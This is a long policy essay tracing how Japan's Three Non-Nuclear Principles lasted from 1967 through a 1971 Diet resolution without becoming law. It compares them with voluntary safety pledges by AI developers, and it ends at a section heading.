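# Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles and voluntary AI developer pledges: how long promises last without a law

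## What a parliamentary resolution and a company pledge bind

Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles are a national policy not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into Japan. The wording comes from a sentence Prime Minister Eisaku Sato spoke to a parliamentary committee on 11 December 1967, which is the whole text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. In November 1971 the House of Representatives, the stronger house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), endorsed the principles in a resolution. The Diet has never made them law, but governments have continued to declare them policy for more than five decades.

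Japan relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. This complicates the third principle, non-introduction. Japan can keep the first two by its own restraint, but the third also depends on what American ships and aircraft carry.

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and tell the public about their limits. Like Japan's principles, most of these promises have no statute behind them. The parallel is an analogy rather than an established finding, and it has obvious weaknesses, since a cabinet answers to a parliament and a company answers mainly to its owners. It is still useful because Japan provides half a century of evidence about a promise without a law, which AI policy lacks.

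### Five Japanese instruments, in order of legal force

Japan's constitution stands above everything in the table below. The ranking of treaties above statutes is the prevailing view among Japanese lawyers.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Do courts enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The cabinet concludes it and the Diet approves it | The state, by withdrawing on the treaty's own terms | Yes in principle, though courts avoid defence questions |
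| Statute | The Diet, normally by a vote of both houses | The Diet, with another statute | Yes |
| Diet resolution | One house, by a vote of its members | The same house, with another vote | No |
| Cabinet decision | The ministers of the day, jointly | Any later cabinet, without a vote in parliament | No, though courts can review acts that follow from it |
| Minister's statement | One minister, in the Diet or to the press | The minister, a successor or the prime minister | No |

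The caveat about defence goes back to the 1959 Sunagawa case, in which Japan's Supreme Court said it would not judge the security treaty with the United States unless the treaty was plainly unconstitutional.

The three principles differ in their legal basis. Japan's defence white paper, *Defense of Japan 2009*, describes all three as "a fixed national policy" and then cites two legal prohibitions. The Atomic Energy Basic Law prohibits Japan from making or possessing nuclear weapons, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Japan has ratified, forbids it to produce or acquire them. Both concern Japan's own weapons. The white paper lists no comparable law against American weapons that are brought into Japan but remain under American control. If every resolution and policy statement were withdrawn, the first two principles would therefore largely survive as law, but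 the third, which bars nuclear weapons from being brought into Japan, would not.

Writing the principles into a statute would close that gap. The parliament of New Zealand, another American ally, passed a non-nuclear law in June 1987, a year and a half after the government introduced the bill. The legal scholar Kenji Urata (1988), in *非核政策と非核立法* ("Non-nuclear policy and non-nuclear legislation"), pointed out that Japan treated its principles as something like a national creed but still had no such law. The assemblies of Hakodate and Shinhidaka, two municipalities in Hokkaido, have asked for the principles to become law, according to *Record number of Japanese local assemblies urge Takaichi gov't to uphold non-nuclear* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays a count by the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun.

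A governing party with a majority in both houses could repeal a statute, but it would have to introduce a bill and win a vote in each house. Until the repeal passed, a court could hold the government to the statute.

The table places cabinet decisions below resolutions, which can mislead because cabinet decisions have large effects in practice. On 1 July 2014, without a constitutional amendment or referendum, Shinzo Abe's cabinet approved a new reading of Article 9, the constitution's peace clause, to allow some collective self-defence. A US congressional resolution on GovInfo, the American government's publishing service, recounts the cabinet's decision. Japan's National Security Strategy, the first of the three security documents due for revision by the end of 2026, is also a cabinet decision, and it contains a sentence committing Japan to observe the non-nuclear principles. Prime Minister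 Sanae Takaichi told a committee in October 2026 that there was "still room for discussion" about that wording, as Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports from the Nikkei newspaper. Her cabinet can rewrite the sentence without asking the Diet, but it cannot rewrite the 1971 resolution, which the House adopted.

Ministers' statements bind the least. In December 2025, a day after a senior official had said that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told reporters that the government was "firmly maintaining" the principles "as a policy" (Jiji Press, *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, 2025). Such a statement commits the cabinet politically because Article 66(3) of the constitution makes ministers collectively responsible to the Diet. However, an official of the Cabinet Legislation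 Bureau, the government's legal adviser, told a Diet committee in 2001 that a minister may voice a private opinion as a politician while following cabinet policy as a minister. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について* ("Diet answers on disunity within the cabinet") collects this and similar answers.

When ministers contradict each other or committee questioning stalls, the government sometimes draws up a "unified government view" for the responsible minister to read out. No law or rule provides for this practice, according to a Bureau text, *政府統一見解・政府見解* ("Unified government views and government views").

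### What a resolution obliges a cabinet to do

The National Diet Library's *Treaties, Resolutions, Petitions, and Statements of Questions / Written Answers* describes resolutions as the means by which each house expresses its intentions, on subjects from no confidence in the cabinet to congratulations and sympathy. The constitutional scholar Sachiyo Onishi (2015) gives the standard legal account in *内閣の国会に対する責任と二院制* ("The cabinet's responsibility to the Diet and bicameralism"). On this account, resolutions have no direct legal effect, but scholars expect them to have a political one because the house has made its will plain. If the cabinet then does nothing, the house has no organisation, staff or authority to force it to act. One exception is a vote of no confidence by the House of Representatives, after which Article 69 of the constitution requires the cabinet to resign or dissolve the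 House.

Prime ministers have described the duty to follow the principles in stronger terms. The best collection of their statements is Japan Press' *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, though Japan Press, a weekly with links to the Japanese Communist Party, has an interest in the issue. Takeo Miki said in 1975 that future cabinets must not alter the principles. Takeo Fukuda agreed in 1978, likened them to the constitution, and told a committee that any future government must defend them "as long as the resolution is in place".

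Fukuda had given a different reason in November 1971, when he was foreign minister. Nine days before the House voted, he predicted that the policy would last because the Liberal Democratic Party would probably stay in power and its cabinets would carry it on. By 1978 he cited the resolution instead. This change is probably the clearest sign that the vote let a prime minister speak of a duty that did not depend on which party governed. However, the duty carried no sanction and was conditional. Fukuda's son Yasuo, as chief cabinet secretary, later used the comparison with the constitution to make the opposite point, saying that the principles were just like the constitution and that people were calling for the constitution to change.

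Custom gives a resolution a little more force, because a member of the government commonly answers it after a house passes it. In 1954 the deputy prime minister "respectfully" accepted a warning from the upper house, the House of Councillors. After the House of Representatives passed a resolution marking fifty years since the war, the government undertook to embody the essence of the text in its policies, according to a statement printed with "The World and Japan" Database's *Resolution to Renew the Determination for Peace on the Basis of Lessons* (1995). Prime Minister Taro Aso responded in the same way to a vote for nuclear abolition, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Lower House adopts first resolution calling for nuclear abolition* (2009). The reply turns the house's wish into the cabinet's own public promise, which an opposition member can quote to a minister years later.

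Parliamentary resolutions are common. *平成以降の800字以上の本会議決議一覧* ("Plenary resolutions of 800 characters or more since 1989"), compiled by Nippon Ishin no Kai, now in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, lists 69 policy resolutions in the House of Representatives and 75 in the House of Councillors. A typical one, from 2001, called on the government to respect the will of the house and do more about the falling birth rate. Few resolutions of this kind provide a way to tell whether the government has complied.

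Some resolutions fail to achieve their aim. In June 2019 the House of Representatives pressed one of its members, Hodaka Maruyama, to resign over remarks about going to war with Russia. The motion was not legally binding (The Japan Times, 2019), and Maruyama had already refused to resign, saying that the matter was for voters.

Censure motions in the House of Councillors are the strongest evidence that a resolution can have practical effect. Unlike no-confidence votes, they are not provided for in the constitution. Onishi counted 46 votes on such motions up to March 2015, of which 12 passed. Seven of the 12 named an individual minister, and all seven ministers left their posts within seven weeks. Four named a prime minister, and three of those four left office within about four months.

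These numbers somewhat overstate the motions' effect. Two of the three prime ministers fell because they lost general elections, and when a defence chief resigned in 1998, the government denied that the censure was the cause. In the fourth case, the House of Councillors censured Abe in June 2013, but the governing coalition won a majority in that house a month later and he stayed in office. According to Onishi, the earlier motions had force because a hostile majority in the upper house could block the cabinet's bills.

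If that is right, a resolution puts pressure on a cabinet to the extent that people with votes still support it. No blocking majority permanently backs the 1971 resolution. It also calls for restraint without an end date, partly by a foreign navy, which is harder to check than a resignation. Its legal form alone therefore doesn't explain why it has lasted so long.

### Three kinds of AI pledge

A voluntary AI pledge is a public promise by a company that no statute requires it to make. Regulators can still pursue false statements to customers or investors, but they are then enforcing a rule against deception, which a company can usually avoid breaking by openly withdrawing the pledge.

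Some pledges are promises to a government. The main example is from 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce commitments on safety, security and public trust. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, holds the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and classes it as the act of private companies, even though the White House published it. The announcement contains no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken its commitments. The administration said that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. A government that receives such a promise can therefore press companies to keep it and threaten to legislate, but both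 powers weaken when a new administration with other priorities takes office.

Other pledges are texts that several companies sign together. In February 2024, for instance, twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. No signer can rewrite such a text alone, and rivals have some interest in watching each other. But any signer can withdraw or quietly stop complying, and wording that every competitor will accept tends to be loose.

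Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out their own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early one. These frameworks can specify thresholds and consequences, making them far more exact than a text that seven companies have to agree on. They are also the easiest pledges to change, because the company that must obey the rules writes them and can replace them at any time.

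A safety framework most resembles a Japanese cabinet decision. A joint text resembles a treaty but has no legal force. None of the three has a close counterpart to the Diet resolution, in which an elected body other than the one making the promise votes on it and keeps the text in its records. The White House announcement comes closest, but the government received the promises and no legislature voted on them.

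### Whether the text survived, and whether conduct matched it

Whether a promise's text survived and whether conduct matched it are separate questions with different answers. The text has survived if the same words still stand and the promiser still declares them, which anyone can check by comparing versions. Checking conduct may take inspectors, leaks or the opening of an archive. Japan's five decades of official declarations are evidence only of whether the text survived.

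In a silent breach, a promiser breaks a promise while continuing to declare it. Port calls by American warships in Japan are an example. For more than half a century, Japanese governments have told the public that bringing nuclear weapons into a Japanese port by ship counts as "introduction". *非核三原則について* (2022) ("On the Three Non-Nuclear Principles"), a memo on the website of Katsuya Okada, the foreign minister who ordered an inquiry into the matter, describes what the inquiry confirmed in 2010. According to the memo, a confidential record from 1960 required the United States to consult Japan before the "introduction" of nuclear weapons but left existing procedures for the "entry" of ships and aircraft unchanged. The US government took this to mean that port calls needed no consultation. By the definition given to the Japanese public, every nuclear-armed ship that docked broke the third principle,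 while its declared text stayed the same.

In an open revision, the promiser publicly changes or withdraws the promise, so anyone can see the change and object to it. Japan's old restraint on arms exports ended that way. It consisted of guidelines for granting licences under a trade law and a government statement urging caution about exports to destinations the guidelines did not cover. Together they amounted to a near-total ban. Governments then made exceptions one at a time. On 1 April 2014 the cabinet adopted new principles that permitted transfers under stated conditions, as the Cabinet Legislation Bureau text *武器の輸出に対する規制* (2021) ("Restrictions on arms exports") explains.

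Openly revising a promise does more visible damage to it, but silently breaching it may do more harm to the people relying on it, because they keep planning around a restraint that does not exist. A company can also bring its promise into line with its conduct by weakening the promise, so a spotless compliance record may reflect changes to the text. A useful record for either Japan or the AI developers therefore tracks text and conduct separately. Japan's record is long enough to suggest why a promise without a law might last, and how it might weaken in practice. Which of those causes would also affect a company that can rewrite its promise in an afternoon, and which need voters, a parliament and courts?

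## 1967 to 1971: how Japan's principles became a resolution and not a law

### A sentence spoken during the Okinawa talks

Eisaku Sato discussed nuclear weapons in December 1967 largely because of Okinawa. The United States had governed the islands since 1945 and kept nuclear weapons there. A month earlier, Sato and President Lyndon Johnson had agreed to work towards returning them to Japan. Once returned, the islands would either be covered by Japan's policy against nuclear weapons or be an exception to it. According to Akiyama in *Japan's Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Policy*, many people objected to an exception, including members of Sato's own Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which made a nuclear-free return extremely important to him.

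Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes only one sentence of Sato's answer from 11 December. Umebayashi (2004), in *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security*, translates a longer passage from about that date, apparently from the same answer. In it, Sato asked how he could guarantee Japan's safety under the constitution and the three principles, and his solution was the American alliance. He had twice asked Johnson whether the security treaty protected Japan against nuclear attack, and Johnson had said that it did. Sato added that China had already tested nuclear weapons six times. In his argument, the principles limited what Japan could do to protect itself, and the American guarantee made that limit tolerable.

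Sato didn't yet apply the principles to Okinawa. On 16 December, five days after stating them, he told a committee of the House of Councillors that it was too early to decide whether the islands would have nuclear weapons after their return. He said world affairs, public opinion and technology might all change in the next two or three years. Shinohara (2019) reports this exchange in *日本社会党による国会質問の一側面* ("One aspect of the Japan Socialist Party's questions in the Diet"), a study of how one opposition member used the principles against the government.

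The individual principles were older than Sato's premiership. In 1954 the deputy prime minister, Taketora Ogata, said that Japan's own forces would not have atomic weapons, but that Japan should not interfere with what American forces held. Nobusuke Kishi reversed the second part in 1957, saying that Japan would refuse American nuclear weapons too. Umebayashi therefore argues that Sato's innovation was to rely on American nuclear deterrence for Japan's defence. His own evidence suggests this is slightly overstated, because the defence minister had already called such reliance "our formal policy" in October 1964, shortly before China's first nuclear test. Sato's innovation was probably to combine the prohibitions and this reliance in one declared policy.

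### Four pillars and the dispute over a resolution

He did this on 30 January 1968. Akiyama places the announcement in Sato's annual policy speech, but the official gazette, which a documentary volume of Masayoshi Ohira's memoirs reprints, has it in a reply to a question about that speech. Ohira, then the LDP's policy chief and later prime minister, asked the question on the party's behalf. Sato answered that Japan's nuclear policy had roughly four pillars:

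1. Japan would not develop nuclear weapons, allow anyone to bring them in, or hold them.
2. It wanted to see nuclear weapons abolished, but would work for the time being on whatever disarmament was practicable.
3. It would defend itself against conventional attack, and would continue to rely on the American nuclear deterrent against nuclear threats.
4. It would pursue the peaceful use of nuclear energy as a top national priority.

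After Sato stated the first pillar, someone in the chamber shouted at him not to lie, and he replied that he was not lying. According to Shinohara, no prime minister had used the phrase "three non-nuclear principles" before this. The ministry's English version of the December statement also contains the phrase, but the ministry probably took it from Sato's January remarks.

The heckling came shortly after the American aircraft carrier Enterprise called at the port of Sasebo amid large protests. Ohira attributed the protests partly to a fear that the United States was turning Japan into a nuclear base. He also complained that people were spreading the idea that the government secretly meant to tolerate the introduction of nuclear weapons. Even so, Ohira and Sato both told the House that the governing and opposition parties agreed almost completely on nuclear policy, though Sato made one exception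 for the security treaty.

That exception explains much of the dispute over a resolution. The Socialists, the largest opposition party, wanted unarmed neutrality, so they could vote for the first pillar but not the third. In 1968 the LDP held that the four pillars belonged together, so the Diet should not endorse the first alone. A vote on just the three principles would have given the House's backing to the restraint but left the American guarantee as only government policy.

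Some conservatives also wanted to keep the option of building a Japanese bomb. Akiyama describes their fear of losing it during the debate over the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Japan signed only in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976. The same people probably disliked a resolution for the same reason, although it would have been easier to undo than the treaty.

### What the principles could do before anyone voted on them

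Yanosuke Narazaki, a Socialist known as the Diet's "bomb man" for his hostile questioning, began working on the principles 29 days after Sato's reply. He planned to call them the "greatest common denominator" between parties that disagreed about nearly everything else in defence, and then to demand a Diet resolution and a United Nations resolution to give them effect. He wanted Sato, as leader of the LDP, to help pass both. This account draws on Shinohara's comparison of Narazaki's notebooks with the Diet minutes.

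Narazaki privately thought that the principles were ineffective as they stood, and the notebooks describe them as full of falsehood. But he used his questions to tell ministers what they would have to do if they were serious about the principles, rather than to attack the principles themselves. He never presented the whole plan in the Diet, perhaps because the detailed exchanges used up his time. Shinohara also thinks he may have held back on purpose, to avoid exposing differences with his party's policy.

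The detailed exchanges did get results. For eight years the government had said that an oral "gentlemen's agreement" required the United States to consult Japan before bringing in nuclear weapons, and had refused to put it in writing. Narazaki argued in February 1968 that non-introduction could hardly rest on a spoken promise. In April the government gave the Diet a written version. (An official inquiry in 2010 concluded that no such oral agreement had existed.)

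He also produced a 1966 defence research plan that included money for an anti-missile missile, a weapon that at the time implied a nuclear warhead. The government called the plan secret, and the committee stopped work for ten hours. The next day officials handed over a copy with the missile item removed. The defence chief then admitted that the original document was genuine but said it was an early draft.

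Narazaki's third line of questioning came closest to asking for a legal rule. The government held that foreign warships had a right of "innocent passage" through Japanese waters even if they carried nuclear weapons. Narazaki pointed to Article 23 of the convention on the territorial sea, then before the Diet, which lets a coastal state order a warship to leave if it ignores the state's rules on passage. He argued that Japan could therefore make a rule against nuclear-armed ships without breaking international law. Foreign Minister Takeo Miki disagreed in March. But on 17 April he told a committee that Japan did not regard the passage of such ships as innocent and reserved the right to refuse it.

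Shinohara claims only that Narazaki's questions helped to prompt these changes. Even on that reading, the declared policy gave a minority party a way to influence the government, although no resolution or statute backed it. But Miki's change was only a minister's answer in committee, and a successor could have reversed it.

### The bargain of 24 November 1971

The United States and Japan signed the agreement to return Okinawa in June 1971. It did not mention nuclear weapons directly. It said that the return would be consistent with Japanese government policy as described in a 1969 communiqué by Sato and President Richard Nixon. The communiqué referred to the Japanese people's feelings about nuclear weapons and reserved the American position on prior consultation. The Diet did not know that Sato and Nixon had also signed a secret minute in 1969 that allowed the weapons back in an emergency.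 Both countries' legislatures had to consider the agreement that autumn. The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held the hearings recorded in *Okinawa Reversion Treaty* (1971) on 27 to 29 October, and a special committee of Japan's House of Representatives worked on the agreement in November.

On 16 November Narazaki told that committee that there were nuclear weapons at the American base at Iwakuni, on Japan's main island. His evidence was circumstantial but specific: photographs of a storehouse that matched American security rules for nuclear storage, and a base telephone directory with a number for a unit that handled nuclear weapons. The government replied the next day that the storehouse held ordinary cannon shells and that there were no American nuclear weapons in Japan, relying on a report from the American military for both statements. Foreign Minister Takeo Fukuda added that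 prior consultation covered only nuclear warheads and medium- and long-range missiles, and Narazaki said he was astonished that a "nuclear-free" Okinawa might mean so little.

The LDP cut the committee's debate short that same day and forced the agreement through. It had enough seats to do the same in the full House, but it could not create the appearance of national consent by itself. A vote on the return of Japanese territory with the opposition benches empty would have looked bad in Okinawa as well as Tokyo.

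Two smaller opposition parties helped end the impasse by attending the session on 24 November. They were Komeito, which had grown out of a Buddhist lay movement, and the moderate Democratic Socialist Party. Both voted against the agreement, which passed, and the LDP joined them in adopting a resolution on nuclear weapons and the bases. The Socialists and Communists stayed away in protest at the events of 17 November. No one present opposed the resolution, but the party that had pressed the government hardest about the principles did not vote.

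The title was 非核兵器ならびに沖縄米軍基地縮小に関する決議, roughly "Resolution on non-nuclear weapons and the reduction of US bases in Okinawa". It has two paragraphs, which Okinawa Prefecture reprints in a collection of Diet and cabinet texts about the bases. In the first, the House said the government should observe the three principles and, when Okinawa was returned, use "appropriate means" to make clear that it had no nuclear weapons and that none would come in afterwards. In the second, the House said the government should promptly take steps towards the future consolidation and reduction of the American bases there.

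The resolution was vague on the most important points. It did not define "introduction" or mention ships, although Narazaki and others had been asking about ships for years. It called on the government to make clear that the weapons had gone, but not to inspect anything, so an American assurance like the one about Iwakuni might be enough. Despite the resolution's later reputation, the principles took up only half a sentence in a text that was otherwise about Okinawa.

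The speech introducing the resolution was grander. According to Japan Press, the speaker said that the Diet, the supreme organ of the state, was declaring the principles to be "a national will" when they had previously been only government policy, and that this would establish them as the nation's fundamental policy. Japan Press attributes the speech to Sato's government, but members of the House normally introduce resolutions, so one of the sponsors may have given it. If so, the speech is better evidence of what the parties hoped the vote would do than of what the cabinet thought it had accepted.

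*非核三原則について*, the memo on Katsuya Okada's website, lists Sato's committee answer in December 1967, the policy speech in January 1968 and the House of Representatives' resolution in November 1971. Some reference works wrongly say that the Diet adopted the principles in 1968, probably because they confuse the resolution with Sato's reply to Ohira. He gave that reply on the floor of the House, but nobody voted on it. Even for 1971, "the Diet" is too broad, since only one of its two houses had voted. The memo's first entry for a vote by the full House of Councillors is from 1982.

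### Why no statute followed

Governments have usually answered calls for a law by saying that it is unnecessary because the principles are already firmly established as national policy. The resolution strengthened that answer, because a minister could then say that a law would only repeat what the House had declared.

This is a reasonable argument for the first two principles, which the Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 already covered. Umebayashi found that nobody in the Diet had argued at the time for keeping a military option. The argument is much weaker for the third principle, because the Diet had legislated only on Japan's own use of nuclear energy, not on what an ally brought in.

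Critics explain the difference by pointing to the alliance. The historian Ryota Murai, writing in Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues' *50 Years Later* (2024), sees a contradiction between relying on American nuclear weapons for protection and refusing to let them in. Sato's private diplomacy suggests that in a crisis he would have chosen protection over keeping the weapons out. In 1965 he asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for immediate nuclear retaliation against China if it went to war with Japan, and said the United States could launch it from the sea. The Japan Times' *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China* reports the conversation from declassified Japanese documents. Some readers took the remark as tacit consent to nuclear weapons in Japanese territory. The cabinet of the day denied this, and a commentary published by Hiroshima Peace Media Center responded that the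 government should make the principles legally binding if it wanted people to believe the denial.

The secret minute of 1969 strengthens the critics' case. A statute would have outlawed something Sato had already promised Nixon unless it included an exception for emergencies, and that exception would have revealed the promise. Sato could not have given this reason in public. The conclusion that it decided the matter is an inference, but it fits the facts better than the claim that a law was unnecessary.

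A law against introduction also needed a test that someone could apply, a difficulty Narazaki had seen in 1968. American law kept the location of warheads secret, and no navy would volunteer it, so in the notebooks Narazaki dismissed arguments about whether a particular ship had unloaded its warheads as "barren". Narazaki proposed a rule based on the type of unit, which would keep out anything that belonged to America's nuclear strategic forces, whether or not it was carrying warheads that day. Japan could have enforced such a rule, but it would also have shut out some of the forces that the third pillar relied on, and it is hard to imagine an LDP cabinet sponsoring it.

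A resolution let the parties avoid that choice. Sato got the agreement through the House with part of the opposition present and without having to define "introduction". The return of Okinawa and the principles both helped him win the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. Komeito and the Democratic Socialists could tell voters that they had opposed the agreement and still got something for Okinawa, including a written demand for fewer bases. The Socialists got the Diet resolution that Narazaki had planned to demand, and could quote it to ministers without having helped the LDP pass anything.

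## 1971 to 2022: what kept the principles in place

Twenty-five people served as prime minister between Sato's departure in July 1972 and the end of 2022, six of them from parties other than the LDP. In his 1971 prediction, Takeo Fukuda had assumed that the LDP would stay in power, but it lost power in 1993 and again in 2009. The governments that replaced it kept the principles, so the LDP's loyalty to its own policy can't be the whole explanation.

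### Six resolutions, or seven

The usual count of Diet resolutions upholding the principles is six, a figure also given in Japan Press Weekly's *282 municipalities call for Japan's adherence to 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). Okada's memo, *非核三原則について*, lists the six by year and chamber. Each accompanied a treaty or an international meeting.

| Date | Who voted | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 1971 | House of Representatives | Agreement to return Okinawa |
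| April 1976 | Foreign affairs committee, House of Representatives | Approval of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| May 1976 | Foreign affairs committee, House of Councillors | Approval of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| May 1978 | House of Representatives | First UN special session on disarmament |
| 24 May 1978 (not among the six) | House of Councillors | First UN special session on disarmament |
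| May 1982 | House of Representatives | Second UN special session on disarmament |
| May 1982 | House of Councillors | Second UN special session on disarmament |

Two of the six are committee votes, which carry less weight than a vote of the full house, but the count also omits a 1978 vote by the full House of Councillors. That resolution, included in Nippon Ishin no Kai's collection of foreign-policy resolutions, declares that Japan, as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing, upholds the principles as *kokuze*. The word means something like "settled national policy". Some English accounts translate it as "irrevocable policy", which is too strong for a resolution.

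The House of Representatives resolution of 1971 told the government what it should do, while the House of Councillors resolution of 1978 described what Japan already did and used this to support requests that other countries completely ban nuclear tests, cut nuclear arsenals, and set up nuclear-weapon-free zones wherever conditions allowed. The principles had become a credential for Japanese diplomats. The 1978 resolution was probably easy for the LDP to support because it required no new restraint at home.

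The Diet then stopped passing resolutions on the principles. The House of Representatives passed one resolution on the American-Soviet arms talks in May 1985 and another for the sixtieth anniversary of the bombings and the end of the war in August 2005. Both called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, but neither mentioned the three principles. By 2022 the newest of the six resolutions that did was forty years old, and almost no one still in the Diet had voted on it.

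### A sentence that each prime minister inherited

After 1982, prime ministers and their cabinets took over reaffirming the principles. According to Japan Press, Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative who wanted stronger armed forces, told a House of Councillors committee in April 1983 that the principles were national policy. Others gave much the same answer to similar questions, and the exchange became routine in Diet committees.

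The anniversary ceremonies for the bombings gave the routine fixed dates. On 6 August 2011, Naoto Kan pledged in Hiroshima that Japan would "observe its Constitution and firmly maintain the Three Non-Nuclear Principles". He repeated the sentence almost unchanged in Nagasaki three days later. *Examples of Announcements made by the Government of Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes both speeches and a message that Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, sent to a disarmament conference that October.

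A prime minister's restatement of the principles attracts attention only when it is missing. When Shinzo Abe left them out of his Hiroshima speech in August 2015, critics noticed at once, and he then included them in his Nagasaki speech.

Defence documents also repeated the commitment. The guidelines that Kan's government adopted in 2010 said that Japan would "continue to uphold" the principles, according to *Japan Nuclear Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Fumio Kishida's cabinet kept the commitment in the National Security Strategy of December 2022, even though the same strategy abandoned other old restraints. It announced that Japan would acquire missiles able to hit targets on an enemy's territory and would greatly increase defence spending.

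Earlier in 2022 some politicians had asked for a debate on nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement under which American nuclear bombs are kept on allied soil and the allies help plan their use. Kishida told a House of Councillors committee that the principles ruled it out and that the government would not discuss it. The routine sentence gave him a reason to refuse without arguing about whether sharing would make Japan safer.

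### Two principles with law behind them, and one without

Article 2 of the Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 requires that the use of nuclear energy in Japan be "limited to peaceful purposes". The article doesn't mention weapons, but a bomb programme would not be a peaceful use, so a government that wanted one would first have to change the law.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more explicit. Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons agrees "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to accept the transfer of them or of control over them. Under Article III, it also accepts safeguards, which are inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, according to a 2016 treaty summary by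 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

Neither text covers non-introduction. An American warhead at an American base in Japan would not be part of Japan's own nuclear programme, and Japan would not have received it in the treaty's sense as long as American forces kept control of it. NATO members that host American bombs rely on this reading of the treaty. Some other treaty members dispute it, but the United States has held to it since the treaty was negotiated.

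Japan therefore offers something close to a controlled comparison. The same prime minister announced all three principles in one sentence, and the House endorsed them in one vote, but only two had law behind them. The text of all three survived to 2022. Japan kept the first two by building and acquiring no nuclear weapons, but American ships carried them into Japanese ports, contrary to the third. On this evidence, law made little difference to whether governments continued to declare a principle, but may have made a good deal of difference to whether anyone followed it. The comparison is imperfect because international inspectors check the first two principles and nobody checks the third, which also depends on a foreign navy.

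### Why Japan built no bomb

Most writing on Japan's restraint is about why a rich country with nuclear reactors and nuclear-armed neighbours never built a weapon. The usual answer is American protection, and good evidence from inside the government supports it. In 1968, the year he announced the four pillars, Sato secretly commissioned outside experts to study the benefits and drawbacks of a Japanese nuclear weapon. According to NTI's summary of the study, which became public only through a leak in 1994, the experts concluded that nuclear weapons would harm Japan's security and that the American deterrent was enough.

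A Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical ability to make them. The Defense Agency, the forerunner of today's defence ministry, studied the question again in 1995. According to Masako Toki, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the study found that a decision to go nuclear would only damage Japan's security, partly by starting an arms race with China.

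Secret studies are better evidence than speeches here because they were not written to please the public, though a prime minister might also have wanted a negative answer on file. The studies suggest that the people in charge thought the bomb would do Japan more harm than good. If they had found it unthinkable, they would hardly have commissioned studies of it.

If American protection caused Japan's restraint, that restraint should have weakened whenever the protection looked doubtful. In 2009 the Obama administration was considering a narrower role for its nuclear weapons, perhaps including a promise never to use them first. Japan told a commission of the US Congress that such a promise would weaken deterrence in East Asia, as Akiyama describes, and the two governments then began a regular dialogue on the subject. Japan responded to the doubt by asking for more reassurance and made no visible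 move towards a weapon of its own. This fits the explanation but is only a weak test of it, because the guarantee never lapsed and nobody knows what Japan would have done without it.

The drawbacks of a weapons programme are a second possible explanation, though some explain Japan's restraint better than others. If money and technical difficulty had held Japan back, its restraint should have loosened as its civilian nuclear industry grew. The technical obstacles shrank a great deal, but the policy did not change. By the end of 2016 Japan owned 46.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.8 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest at plants in Britain and France. Tatsujiro Suzuki, in a chapter on Japan's "nuclear trilemma", warns that the stock raises proliferation and security risks, and links it with the idea of "latent nuclear deterrence", in which the ability to build a bomb is enough to discourage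 attack.

The political and commercial consequences of abandoning the principles better explain why they lasted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Rumblings of Change in Japanese Nuclear Policy* (2010) points out that Japan's economy depends on trade and would suffer badly from sanctions. Nuclear power increased this exposure because Japan had to import its uranium.

That exposure also explains much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, so it can't have caused principles that Sato stated in 1967. If the treaty mattered, we would expect a hard fight before ratification and quiet afterwards. The fight did take place. Japan ratified the treaty more than six years after signing it, and the official reason was the need to deepen debate in the Diet and build national agreement, according to a JAEA handbook. Some conservatives wanted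 to keep the nuclear option, while industry worried mainly that inspectors would leak commercial secrets and that Japan would face stricter checks than its European competitors. When it signed, the government insisted that nobody should restrict a peaceful nuclear activity merely because it could also help to make weapons.

Two developments ended the deadlock. First, Japan obtained inspection terms equivalent to those of the European Atomic Energy Community. Second, after India's nuclear test in 1974, countries exporting nuclear materials and equipment organised themselves and, on Akiyama's account, made treaty membership a condition of trade. Staying out of the treaty now threatened Japan's electricity supply. The treaty probably restrained Japan as much through the fuel trade as through the wording of Article II.

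In the 1990s, nearly twenty years after Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Japan hesitated before agreeing. Toki quotes a Japanese official who explained that it seemed better not to declare "that we will give up our nuclear option forever and ever". At least one official still thought of the treaty as a commitment that Japan might someday want to leave.

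### Why nobody dropped the third principle

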